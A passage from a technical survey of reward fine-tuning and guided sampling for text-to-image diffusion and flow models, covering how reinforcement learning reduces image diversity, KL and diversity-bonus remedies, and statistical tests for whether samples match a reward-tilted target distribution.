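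This comparison is weak evidence about the KL objective J, because the penalty covered only the network's prediction at the last denoising step, and PickScore does not measure variety. Jena and colleagues repeated the comparison with diversity metrics and found no consistent winner. Adapter scaling generally balanced reward and diversity better for models trained on PickScore, while the KL penalty generally did better for models trained on HPSv2. Their penalty also sent gradients through only the last sampling step. The best KL weight was about 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 10 for SDXL, and the smaller model broke down at weights that worked well for the larger one.

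A KL penalty on the whole path can preserve more variety at a similar reward, as the earlier comparison of Adjoint Matching with DRaFT-1 showed.

### Using the base model early

Jena and colleagues propose Annealed Importance Guidance, which leaves training alone and mixes the two models during sampling:

γ(t) s_base(x_t, t) + (1 − γ(t)) s_tuned(x_t, t).

The weight γ(t) falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the clean image, so the base model determines the composition and the tuned model refines it. The method derives from a sequence of products of the two models' distributions, but as with composed prompts, following the mixed score does not move samples exactly from one product to the next.

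Of the two ideal flows, the result resembles the one that moves uphill in reward. The base model largely determines how common each composition is, and late steps raise the reward within each one. The reward-tilted distribution would also make high-reward compositions more common. Jena and colleagues assume that every composition has a high-reward version nearby. They consider this reasonable for style but doubtful for the number or arrangement of objects, and the method did not improve prompt following much.

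The mixed sampler preserved variety. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL trained on PickScore, it balanced reward and diversity better than either adapter scaling or the KL penalty, though its lead was smaller for models trained on HPSv2. The diversity metrics compared each model with the base, so the base scored perfectly by definition, and a model that matched the tilted distribution exactly would score lower. In a user study, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes on sets of nine images and preferred the mixed sampler to plain DRaFT for both diversity and quality. The study did not include adapter scaling or the KL penalty.

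*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov et al., 2025) switches from the base model to the tuned one instead of mixing their scores, and trains the tuned model specifically for the late steps. Training adds noise to real photographs, denoises them with the model and backpropagates the reward through the last step. It also uses an ordinary denoising loss to limit overfitting. Every fourth update is standard ReFL. The table shows models trained on HPSv2.1, with diversity measured by the average DINO distance between images for the same prompt.

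| Generator | Method | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL | 37.8 | 1.16 | 0.172 |
| | ReFL with Annealed Importance Guidance | 36.1 | 1.02 | 0.231 |
| | ReFL after a switch from the base | 36.8 | 1.07 | 0.220 |
| | ImageReFL | 37.0 | 1.18 | 0.220 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 39.3 | 1.48 | 0.153 |
| | ReFL with Annealed Importance Guidance | 37.5 | 1.30 | 0.233 |
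| | ReFL after a switch from the base | 37.0 | 1.45 | 0.232 |
| | ImageReFL | 37.0 | 1.52 | 0.212 |

All three alternatives to plain ReFL had lower training reward than it did but 28 to 52 percent more diversity. Of the three, only ImageReFL did not also lower ImageReward, which none of the models had trained on. In a study with 20 participants, ImageReFL's win rate against ReFL was 69 to 77 percent for diversity. For attractiveness, it was 69 to 73 percent in three of four settings and 46 percent in the other.

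### Better gradients for the same objective

Much of the later work improves the gradient without changing the objective. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) adds known noise to an image and uses that noise to recover a clear picture, so that the reward model can give useful gradients at early steps. It also penalizes changes that raise the reward for irrelevant reasons. This improves the reward function, but the expected reward still has the same kind of narrow optimum.

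*LeapAlign* (2026) backpropagates through two long jumps instead of the full sampling path. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) describes FlowBP, which stores the path without gradients, then recomputes only a few steps with gradients. The reward model scores the actual finished image, and the gradient passes through at most one of the matrices that cause it to explode.

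On FLUX.1-dev, 300 training iterations raised HPSv2.1 from 0.302 to 0.393 with ReFL, 0.406 with LeapAlign and 0.413 with the best FlowBP variant. That variant also raised GenEval from 63 to 70 percent. PickScore and ImageReward, which were not used in training, rose too. These runs show no sign of overfitting to the reward after 300 iterations. However, the main comparisons measure preference, quality and prompt following, not how much variety across seeds the models lost.

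Other methods change the objective. Adjoint Matching adds the KL penalty, and Nabla-GFlowNet, a baseline in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), also targets the reweighted base distribution. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds rewards that depend on the whole set of generated images, such as their average distance from one another. The objective is then no longer a simple average over single images, so a varied distribution can be optimal. The paper reports up to 29 percent more diversity than training with a KL penalty at the same peak reward.

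## How much diversity does reinforcement learning remove?

On GenEval, a widely used benchmark, reinforcement learning made the images for each prompt about a third less varied. Zhang and Liu (2026) measured this in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after Flow-GRPO training for GenEval, with rewards from the benchmark's object detector. An image either satisfies a GenEval prompt or does not, so their data can also be used to test whether the trained model behaves like a reward-tilted version of its base model.

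### Sharpening and unlocking

Zhang and Liu used the 553 official GenEval prompts, none of which appears in the training set. For each prompt, they generated 32 images from each model with a deterministic sampler and the same 32 starting noises. An image counted as correct only if it met every part of the prompt, with exactly the requested number of each object. The share of correct images rose from 0.51 to 0.91. (GenEval's official rule tolerates extra objects and gives 0.64 and 0.94.)

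They then worked out how many base images it takes to match one image from the trained model. If m of n base images are correct, the chance that a random k of them include at least one correct image is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The last column below gives the factor by which the odds of a correct image rose, computed from the two averages.

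| Skill | Correct, base | Correct, trained | Base images needed to match one trained image | pass@32, base and trained | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 4 | 1.00, 1.00 | 9 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.99, 0.99 | 19 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.99, 1.00 | 13 |
| Colors | 0.71 | 0.89 | 5 | 0.96, 0.97 | 3 |
| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.79 | 8 | 0.90, 0.98 | 6 |
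| Position | 0.16 | 0.94 | more than 128 | 0.69, 1.00 | 82 |

Zhang and Liu call a skill "sharpened" if 32 or fewer base images match one trained image and pass@32 rises by no more than 0.02. The top four skills qualify. The base model could already solve nearly all of these prompts within 32 attempts, and training made it succeed on the first. Only position is "unlocked", meaning that even 32 base images don't match one trained image. Attribute binding (giving each object its own color) and text rendering are mixed. In text rendering, a separate Flow-GRPO checkpoint raised the success rate from 0.19 to 0.64 and correctly rendered 37 of 42 strings that the base model had always got wrong.

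The base model had some chance of success even on unlocked prompts. On 31 of the 100 position prompts, it failed all 32 attempts, but 96 more attempts at each prompt produced 56 correct images in total, or about 2 percent. The trained model solves the same prompts 93 percent of the time. Most of the difference is in the layout. The base model drew both objects in 28 percent of its images for these prompts, but arranged them as requested in only 5 percent of those. When the trained model drew both objects, it arranged them as requested 98 percent of the time.

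When 2 percent of the images generated for a prompt are correct, a training group of 24 contains no correct image about 60 percent of the time, and the model cannot learn from such a group where to put the objects. Zhang and Liu suggest that it learns this from other prompts. The base model largely ignores words such as "left of", and correcting this on prompts where some images succeed also corrects it on other prompts, because all prompts share the same weights.

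Zhang and Liu's own smaller training run on position prompts fits this account. After 26,000 images, the success rate had risen from about 0.17 to 0.24, but it was still 0.04 or below on prompts that the base model had never solved. After 78,000 images, the success rate on these prompts reached 0.45 if both objects had appeared in training and 0.11 to 0.14 if at least one had not. This was a single run, and they did not directly measure how updates on one prompt affect another.

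### Does one factor fit every prompt?

With a pass-or-fail reward, exp(r/β) is exp(1/β) for a correct image and 1 for an incorrect one. An exact tilt therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, exp(1/β), on every prompt. The measured factors range from 3 to 82.

Dividing rewards by each group's standard deviation would make the temperature vary between prompts, but not by enough to explain the measured difference. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is 0.45 at the base model's success rate on colors and 0.37 at its success rate on position. The ratio between the logarithms of the two factors should then be about 1.2, but the measured ratio is 3.7.

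Skill averages are a rough guide because they understate the factor when prompts start at different rates. If two prompts start at 0.1 and 0.9 and a tilt multiplies the odds of both by 10, their average rises from 0.50 to 0.76, so the odds of the average rise by a factor of only about 3. Grouping prompts by their starting rate gives a better test. The factors below use the middle of each range, and the top row uses the 96 further attempts.

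| Base successes in 32 | Position, trained | Factor | Other skills, trained | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 700 | 0.31 | 30 |
| 1–2 | 0.91 | 200 | 0.44 | 16 |
| 3–8 | 0.97 | 160 | 0.82 | 22 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.93 | 21 |
| 17–32 | 1.00 | — | 0.97 | 10 |

Except for position, a single factor of around 20 fits fairly well, which corresponds to a β of about a third. When Zhang and Liu applied 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the trained adapter, the odds on two-object prompts were 1, 2, 4.6, 9 and 19. The odds roughly doubled at each step, which is also what would happen if scaling the adapter strengthened a tilt.

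Position prompts do not fit a common factor. They end between 0.91 and 1.00 wherever they start, but a common factor of 82 would bring the hardest group to only about 0.61.

The real reward is graded, which complicates the test. On position prompts, an image with both objects in the wrong arrangement receives 0.75, and one with an object missing or doubled receives 1/3. An exact tilt would therefore use a smaller factor for prompts whose failures mostly score 0.75, and it should reduce the failures scoring 1/3 more than those scoring 0.75. But the share of images scoring 0.75 fell 15-fold, from 24.3 to 1.6 percent, while the share scoring 1/3 fell only 11-fold, from 38.3 to 3.6 percent. These are again averages over different prompts, and detector errors may keep some failures from disappearing, but they do not support a graded tilt either.

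### Correct images became more alike

A tilt also leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded images unchanged. Every correct image has a reward of 1, even under the graded scheme, so training should not change the mix of correct images. This prediction holds at any temperature, even one that varies between prompts.

Zhang and Liu measured variety on 200 prompts, with eight images each, as the average distance between the images' DINOv2 features. The distance fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after reinforcement learning. Failed images are varied, and producing fewer of them could explain some of the drop, so Zhang and Liu repeated the measurement on correct images only. On the 127 prompts for which both models had at least three correct images, the distance fell from 0.34 to 0.24. It fell for every skill, by 21 percent for single objects and 42 percent for counting.

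The initial-value bias of the path penalty does not explain why correct images come from a narrower range of starting noises than in the base model. At that penalty's optimum, the range would be wider than the base model's.

If a user instead generates eight images with the base model and picks a correct one at random, the correct images keep their original proportions. Using the same detector to choose among the eight recovers 90 percent of reinforcement learning's gain on the five skills other than position and 41 percent on position, but it requires eight times as much sampling.

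### The target, the optimizer and the reward

Reinforcement learning can reduce diversity because the target distribution is narrower than the base model's, because the optimizer doesn't reach the target distribution, or because the reward doesn't accurately measure how good an image is.

On GenEval, the target accounts for little of the lost diversity. Dropping the failures from the base model's images, which is what a very strong tilt would do, lowers the average distance only from 0.36 to 0.34. Most of the remaining drop to 0.24 must come from the optimizer. This split is approximate because the two averages cover different sets of prompts. With a human-preference reward, almost no two images get the same score, so even an exact sampler could lose much more diversity, but nobody has measured how much.

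Errors in the reward change the target distribution. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (CVPR 2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues describe models that converge on a single style or on overexposed images because the reward model scores them highly. They call this preference mode collapse and treat it as a form of reward hacking. To counter it, they learn a correction in the reward model's embedding space and apply it to the reward during training.

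Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to measure the loss of diversity. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of attribute, and each prompt names the attribute the image should have. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can still produce different things on request, not whether one prompt gives different images across seeds.

The GenEval detector makes errors too. For "a purple bear", the base model draws a toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear and marks wrong. The Flow-GRPO checkpoint trained with a KL penalty kept drawing toys and scored 0 out of 32. A checkpoint trained without the penalty switched to live animals and scored 32. But it also gave every image the same pale background, and its success rate fell more than 0.1 below the base model's on ten prompts, while the checkpoint with the penalty fell that far on only one. For "a cow and a horse", for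 instance, the base model had 9 successes, the checkpoint with the penalty had 30, and the one without it had 3.

### Constant entropy, falling variety

In language models, a common safeguard against collapse is a bonus for policy entropy, the randomness of each decision. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, explain why this bonus cannot work for flow models. Each stochastic step adds Gaussian noise with a preset variance v, so in d dimensions its entropy is

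(d/2)(1 + log(2πv)).

Training changes only the mean of each step, which does not affect the step's entropy, so the entropy of whole paths is constant too. But path entropy is the entropy of the finished images plus the entropy of the paths that lead to each image, so training can send more paths to fewer images without changing the total.

Tan and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The average distance between DINO features fell from 0.70 to 0.54. A KL penalty kept it at 0.61, but PickScore then rose only from 0.226 to 0.233, compared with 0.243 without the penalty.

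They attribute the collapse to the mode-seeking reverse KL divergence, because each update reduces that divergence between the model and a tilt of its previous version. But a reverse KL drops clusters only when the network cannot represent the target, whereas repeated tilting, as in DAV, narrows the distribution even if every update is exact. Changing the direction of the penalty also made little difference in a study of autoregressive image generators, which produce an image token by token. In *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training*, Chiang, Duan and colleagues (2026) replaced the reverse KL penalty with a forward one, and the LPIPS diversity of the generator Janus-7B on GenEval prompts fell from 0.418 to 0.409.

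Tan and colleagues counter the loss of diversity with a bonus for perceptual entropy. It compares the features of the noisy image after each step with the features of the step's mean, and rewards steps whose noise makes a visible difference. With a moderate weight, PickScore reached 0.240 and the DINO distance was 0.66. Doubling the weight lowered PickScore to 0.235 and raised the DINO distance to 0.78, which is higher than the base model's. The bonus can therefore create variety that the base model did not have, which is a different goal from matching the reward-tilted distribution.

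### The early denoising steps

In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied when variety arises by making images share part of their denoising path and measuring how similar the results were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66 percent of the change in diversity. The usual KL penalty is weakest in these steps because it divides the squared difference between step means by the noise variance, which is largest at the start.

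DiverseGRPO removes this division and penalizes only the first four steps. It also clusters the images for each prompt and gives each image a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the size of the image's cluster. If 24 images form clusters of 20 and 4, each image in the large cluster gets a bonus of 1.1 and each image in the small one gets 2.4. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiverseGRPO had a DreamSim diversity of 0.152, compared with 0.128 for Flow-GRPO at nearly the same PickScore. On FLUX, the diversity scores were 0.158 for DiverseGRPO and 0.138 for Flow-GRPO.

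The baseline in these comparisons had no KL penalty, so they do not show how much DiverseGRPO improves on a baseline with a well-chosen one. Dividing by the noise variance also makes the penalty a KL divergence between paths, so without that division the optimum is no longer tied to p*. Liu and colleagues explain the collapse by applying the replicator equation to clusters. As the previous section showed, that equation produces an ever stronger tilt, so in this account diversity falls because training pushes toward reward with nothing to limit the tilt, not because the optimizer fails.

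*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) also singles out the early denoising steps but trains them first, whereas the earlier B²-DiffuRL started with the late ones. iADD updates 5 of the 20 steps at first, then 10, 15 and all 20. During training it also keeps four particles per prompt, dropping unpromising ones and branching the others. Neupane and colleagues argue that updating fewer steps shrinks the range of possible images less, and their measurements of the sampler's volume change support this.

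iADD and DiverseGRPO do not really conflict. Matching the tilted distribution requires changing how often each composition appears. Only the early denoising steps can do this, but errors in those steps also reduce variety the most. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with animal prompts, iADD reached a CLIP score of 0.383 and an LPIPS diversity of 0.769, compared with 0.389 and 0.762 for DanceGRPO. The gain in variety within a prompt was therefore about 1 percent. The gain on difficult prompts was much larger, with success rates of 78 percent for iADD and 62 percent for DanceGRPO.

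### Paying for variety

DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, combines three changes. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a group with similar rewards, leaving out the extremes. It adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training. It also rewards each image for its distance from the others in its group. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* attributes collapse partly to the target narrowing at small β and partly to the optimizer. At any β, the KL penalty acts only on images that the model still generates, so once a cluster disappears from the samples, no gradient brings it back.

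These results are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct images.

| Method | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.17 | 0.647 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.376 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.401 | 39.1 |
| GARDO | 0.85 | 0.444 | 43.1 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.86 | 0.440 | 42.6 |
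| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.469 | 44.0 |

Of the trained models, DRIFT has the highest reward and the most diversity, but it still loses more than a quarter of the base model's DreamSim diversity and about 40 percent of its Vendi score.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* includes a theorem that the diversity bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the bonus is a sum of differences between successive steps. But the sum reduces to the diversity of the finished images, which depends on what the model generates, so the bonus does change the optimum. Passaro and colleagues show how. Their framework, Distributional Functional Rewards, includes DRIFT's bonus as a special case, and its optimum satisfies

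p*(x) ∝ p(x) exp((r(x) + λ b(x; p*))/β),

where b is the bonus and λ its weight. The target is still a tilt, but the bonus depends on the target itself, so the equation has to hold at a fixed point.

If the diversity measure scores cars of the same color as identical and cars of different colors as unrelated, DRIFT's bonus with λ = β changes the base model's ratio of nine red cars to one blue car to about 4.7 to 1 at the optimum. Another version of the framework rewards an image's average distance from the current model's images minus its average distance from the base model's images. At a ratio of nine to one, this bonus is zero for both colors, so the ratio doesn't change. This version therefore preserves the base model's biases along with its variety, while DRIFT's bonus pushes the colors toward an even split regardless of the base model's ratio.

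### How far a stronger KL penalty goes

Raising the KL weight is the simpler option, and Passaro and colleagues tested how much diversity it can recover. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with RAM, a fast method that trains the generator on its own images, weighted by reward. To keep the comparison fair, they measured every model when it first reached a score of 0.95.

| Method | DreamSim diversity at GenEval 0.95 |
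|---|---|
| Base (GenEval 0.63) | 0.302 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.155 |
| RAM, KL weight 1 | 0.163 |
| RAM, KL weight 2 | 0.170 |
| RAM, KL weight 3 | 0.184 |
| RAM, KL weight 4 | did not reach 0.95 |
| RAM, KL weight 2, with distance from the base | 0.200 |
| RAM, KL weight 2, with DRIFT's bonus | 0.218 |

Tripling the KL weight recovered only about 15 percent of the variety that RAM had lost, and a weight of 4 kept the model from reaching the required score. When the required score was 0.96, only a weight of 2 worked. In a text-rendering task, diversity rose from 0.128 at a weight of 2 to 0.192 at a weight of 5, compared with 0.258 for the base model. A weight of 6 again kept the model from reaching the required score.

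The penalty in these runs is the squared difference between the trained and base velocities, weighted across noise levels in a way that Passaro and colleagues call heuristic. This penalty can be large even when the images have barely changed, so a failure at weight 4 does not prove that an exact KL penalty on images would fail at the same reward. The GenEval figures suggest that an exact penalty would not fail, because a model that drew only correct images, in the same proportions as the base model, would score 1.00 and lose very little variety.

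## How can one test whether samples match the target?

Papers on steering usually report an average reward together with a diversity score or a Fréchet distance. These numbers cannot show that samples follow the tilted distribution, because many distributions share them. In the three-image example, suppose the images are all equally different, and measure diversity by the chance that two independent samples differ. Two samplers can then have the same scores:

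| | Image A | Image B | Image C | Average reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt, β = 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Another sampler | 0.455 | 0.278 | 0.266 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The second row is not a tilt at any temperature, because only β = 1 gives an average reward of 0.81.

Real samplers have the same problem. Jain and colleagues steered an unconditional model of handwritten digits toward even or odd digits, using a classifier's log-probability as the reward. They compared the samples with real digits of the requested kind, which should be close to the target.

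| Method | Average reward | CLIP diversity | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-gradient guidance | −0.002 | 0.572 | 0.123 |
| Twisted Diffusion Sampler | −0.001 | 0.576 | 0.053 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | −0.003 | 0.583 | 0.027 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | −0.010 | 0.597 | 0.007 |

The rewards and diversity scores are nearly equal, while the Fréchet distances differ by a factor of 17. Fréchet distance was informative here because the comparison images approximated the target. It compares only the mean and covariance of image features, so even a distance of zero would not prove that the samples match the target.

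### The reward-ratio test

Base samples and their rewards allow a sharper test. Let h_p(ρ) be the density of reward ρ among base images. The tilt multiplies the probability of every image with reward ρ by the same factor, so the density of that reward under the target is

h*(ρ) = h_p(ρ) exp(ρ/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives

log(h*(ρ)/h_p(ρ)) = ρ/β − log Z.

A tester can measure how often each reward occurs among images from the base model and the aligned model, then plot the log of the ratio (aligned over base) against the reward. For an exact tilt, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β and an intercept equal to minus the log of the base model's average of exp(r/β).

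In the table of three images, the log-ratios for the exact tilt are −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44, so their slope is 1 per unit of reward. The other sampler's log-ratios are −0.43, 0.11 and 1.67, with a slope of 0.54 between the first two images and 1.57 between the last two. With 1,000 images from the base and 1,000 from the sampler, both slopes would differ from 1 by more than three standard errors.

The curve's shape also helps identify what went wrong. If rewards are normal with standard deviation 1, the best of four images has the same average reward as a tilt whose log-ratio is a line with slope 1.03. The log-ratio for best-of-four is log 4 + 3 log F(ρ), where F(ρ) is the share of base images with rewards below ρ. Its slope falls from 4.6 at one standard deviation below the base mean to 0.86 at one above and 0.17 at two above. Best-of-four therefore removes poor images more thoroughly than the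 tilt does but barely favors the best images over other very good ones.

Logistic regression avoids grouping rewards into bins. The tester labels each image by its source and fits the log-odds of the label as a linear function of reward. The coefficient estimates 1/β, and adding a squared term tests whether the relationship is linear. Because Z differs between prompts, a regression on several prompts needs a separate intercept for each. The tester must also generate the base images with the same classifier-free guidance and number of steps as the base distribution, since these settings affect p.

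### The equal-reward test

A sampler can pass the reward-ratio test and still produce the wrong mix of images at each reward level. In the earlier car example, the exact tilt keeps the base's nine-to-one ratio of red to blue cars, but a sampler that draws only red cars can still have the right distribution of rewards.

The equal-reward test compares the mix of images that the two models produce at the same reward. The tester can sort the images by color, composition or any other attribute. With 400 images from each model, a rise in the share of red cars from 90 to 95 percent is 2.7 standard errors.

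Two images rarely have exactly the same learned reward, so the comparison has to use images whose rewards fall within a narrow band. Within a band of width w, an exact tilt changes the odds between two images by a factor of at most exp(w/β). If the band is a tenth of β wide, the odds change by at most about 10 percent, and weighting the base images by exp(r/β) corrects for this change.

The reward-ratio and equal-reward tests together cover every way to miss the target, by the chain rule for KL divergence:

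KL(q, p*) = KL(h_q, h*) + E[KL(q(x | ρ), p(x | ρ))].

The first term compares the distributions of rewards. The second compares the sampler's images with the target's at each reward ρ, averaged over the sampler's rewards. In practice a tester checks only some attributes of the images, so a clear difference shows that the samples don't match the target, but finding none doesn't rule out differences in other attributes. The second comparison is easiest with pass-or-fail rewards, because all correct images have the same reward. Flow-GRPO failed this comparison on GenEval, where its correct images became more alike.

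### Reweighted reference samples

Base images can also predict what an exact sampler would produce. Give each of n base images the weight it would have in importance resampling,

w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β).

The weighted average of any quantity estimates its average under the target. *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that, when the set of outcomes is finite, the weighted sample converges to the tilted distribution in total variation as n grows.

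The predicted average reward is m(β) = Σ w_i r_i, and the predicted KL divergence from the base is m(β)/β minus the log of the average of exp(r_i/β). For an exact tilt, this predicted divergence must equal the KL divergence between the tilt's reward distribution and the base's, which a tester can estimate from histograms. In the opening example, the predicted divergence is 0.25 nats, and the other sampler's divergence from the base is 0.28. Because that sampler and the tilt have the same average reward, the difference of 0.03 equals the sampler's KL divergence from the tilt.

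The same weights predict diversity. If d_ij is the distance between images i and j, the exact tilt should have an average pairwise distance of about

Σ_{i≠j} w_i w_j d_ij / (1 − Σ w_i²).

This gives a diversity score something to match, and a sampler's variety can be too high as well as too low.

*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* uses the predicted average reward in a sampler called TRAILMIX. At several checkpoints, the method makes quick previews from four particles, scores them and computes the reweighted average reward at different temperatures. It then resamples at the highest temperature for which the average reaches a chosen level, so prompts that the base model handles well get a weaker tilt. With four previews, the estimate is coarse and cannot exceed the best preview's score. TRAILMIX reached 56.3 percent on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared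 with 53.0 for Feynman–Kac steering. This result does not test whether samples match the tilted distribution, because the method returns the highest-reward image.

### When the reference runs out

Reweighting becomes unreliable when a few images hold most of the weight. The effective sample size, 1/Σ w_i², measures this. For large n, it is a fraction

(E_p[exp(r/β)])² / E_p[exp(2r/β)]

of the number of images. In the three-image example, 1,000 base images are worth about 580 at β = 1 and 60 at β = 0.25. For normal rewards with standard deviation s, the fraction is exp(−s²/β²), or exp(−2 KL(p*, p)).

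| s/β | KL in nats | Effective size of 10,000 base images | Base images for an effective size of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 7,800 | 130 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3,700 | 270 |
| 2 | 2 | 180 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 4.5 | about 1 | 810,000 |
| 4 | 8 | none usable | 890 million |

These counts are higher than those at which importance resampling starts to work, because a test needs many well-weighted images.

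At s/β = 4, the target's average reward is four standard deviations above the base mean, while the best of 10,000 base images is typically only 3.9 above it, so no weighting of those images can reproduce the target's average. The effective sample size computed from them can also be too high, because it ignores the high-reward images missing from the sample. The reward-ratio test fails here too, because there are no base images in the reward range of the sampler's images.

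One way around this is to test in stages. Once a weak tilt passes against the base, its samples can serve as the reference for a stronger one. The log-ratio between exact tilts at temperatures β_1 and β_2 has slope 1/β_2 − 1/β_1 in the reward. For normally distributed rewards, four equal stages from the base to s/β = 4 each keep an effective size of 37 percent. However, errors missed in one stage carry over to the next. The diffusion experiment in *CoLT* (2025), which proposes a test for learned posteriors, has a related limitation. It treats the model's own 20-step output as the truth, so it measures loss of quality relative to that output rather than the real target.

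### Distances between sets of samples

With a good reference set, a tester can measure the overall mismatch. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k, which scores the similarity of two samples:

MMD²(q, p*) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ come from q, and y and y′ from p*. For a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are equal.

The Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so many papers use the sliced version. This version projects the samples onto random directions and averages the one-dimensional distances.

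A classifier two-sample test trains a network to tell two sets of samples apart. If the sets are the same size, the best possible accuracy is (1 + D)/2, where D is the total variation distance between the distributions. The two samplers in the opening table have D = 0.11, so the best possible classifier would be right 55.5 percent of the time. An accuracy of 50 percent may mean that the distributions agree or that the classifier is weak.

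These distances can reveal errors that effective sample size misses. Kalaivanan and colleagues ran 256 particles on a 256-dimensional Gaussian mixture with a known posterior.

| Sampler | Effective share of particles | MMD | Sliced Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman–Kac correctors, no resampling | 0.006 | 0.876 | 0.682 |
| Feynman–Kac correctors, resampling at every step | 1.000 | 0.148 | 0.260 |
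| Interacting particles | unweighted | 0.012 | 0.093 |

Resampling makes all weights equal, so the effective share is 1 by construction. The MMD was still 12 times that of the interacting particles.

### Problems with known answers

Gaussian mixtures are the usual test problem because their tilts have exact formulas. With a linear reward b·x, a cluster with mean μ and covariance Σ keeps its shape and moves by Σb/β. Its weight is multiplied by exp(b·μ/β + b·Σb/(2β²)), and all the weights are then rescaled to sum to one. Pachebat and colleagues give the version for quadratic rewards.

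Their own results show that knowing the exact target is not enough to tell whether samples match it. The base has clusters at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), each with variance 1/2, and the exact tilt moves both up by 2. They conclude that iterative tilting recovers this target, but they report negative log-likelihoods of 6.3 to 7.2 nats and squared errors in the mean of 1.6 to 2.2. Exact samples would have a negative log-likelihood of about 2.8 and almost no error in the mean. Unchanged base samples scored against the target would give about 6.8 and 2.0 (averaging the squared error over the two coordinates), and so would exact samples scored against the base by mistake. The reported numbers therefore do not show whether the method worked.

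Other low-dimensional tests give clearer results. *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a reward that depends on the whole distribution of samples. Gradient steering alone moved the particles toward the rewarded distribution but missed the tilted target; with reweighting added, they reached it. Besides testing the checkerboard and mixture samples, Jain and colleagues compared the value estimates that drive the samplers with soft values computed from 1,000 completions. Both the plug-in estimate and the reward of one completed run had high bias and variance, generally worse at high noise.

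A finite set of images can also serve as the base distribution, since tilting it only changes the weight of each image. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) analyzes this case along with Gaussians and Gaussian mixtures.

*A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (Zach, Haouchat and Unser, 2025) warns that Gaussian mixtures can make samplers look better than they are, because extreme values are much rarer in them than in real images. Its benchmark uses signals of 64 values with random jumps between neighbors, some drawn from heavy-tailed distributions. The task is to recover a signal from a noisy or incomplete measurement, which amounts to sampling a tilted distribution whose reward is the measurement's log-likelihood. A Gibbs sampler, which redraws one group of variables at a time from its exact conditional distribution, supplies 200,000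 reference samples per measurement.

Zach and colleagues then check coverage. For each measurement, they rank a sampler's 50 outputs by their true posterior density and check whether the original signal is at least as probable as the 45th. For an exact sampler, this is true about 90 percent of the time. The Gibbs samples came very close to 90 percent. For C-DPS, a standard form of plug-in guidance, and its extension DiffPIR, coverage was almost always zero except on two kinds of signal with rare or extreme jumps. On Gaussian signals, the averages of their samples had squared errors within about 4 percent of the lowest possible, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Zach and colleagues tuned the samplers for accurate averages, which may have made coverage worse.

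*PosteriorBench* (Yao, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of four physics problems, such as inferring underground rock properties from a few wells. For several tasks, they draw many candidates from the prior, simulate the measurement for each, and weight each candidate by how well its simulated measurement fits the observed one. This is the reweighted reference described above, with the log-likelihood as the reward and β = 1. They keep 100 well-fitting candidates as the reference.

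In the optics task, a network that randomly disables some of its units had a smaller error in the posterior mean than the guided sampler FunDPS, 0.155 against 0.161. But its error in the standard deviation was larger, 0.85 against 0.29, and its MMD was twice as high. Yao and colleagues also varied the guidance strength and found that no single value was best for both the mean and the spread.

### Diversity metrics

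The most common diversity metric is the average distance between pairs of images in the features of a neural network. For features z(x) of length 1, Passaro and colleagues show that the average cosine distance is

1 − ‖E[z(x)]‖².

It therefore depends only on the length of the average feature vector. The Vendi score reflects more of the distribution's shape. It equals exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i), where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between n images, divided by n. The score is 1 for identical images and n for completely unrelated ones.

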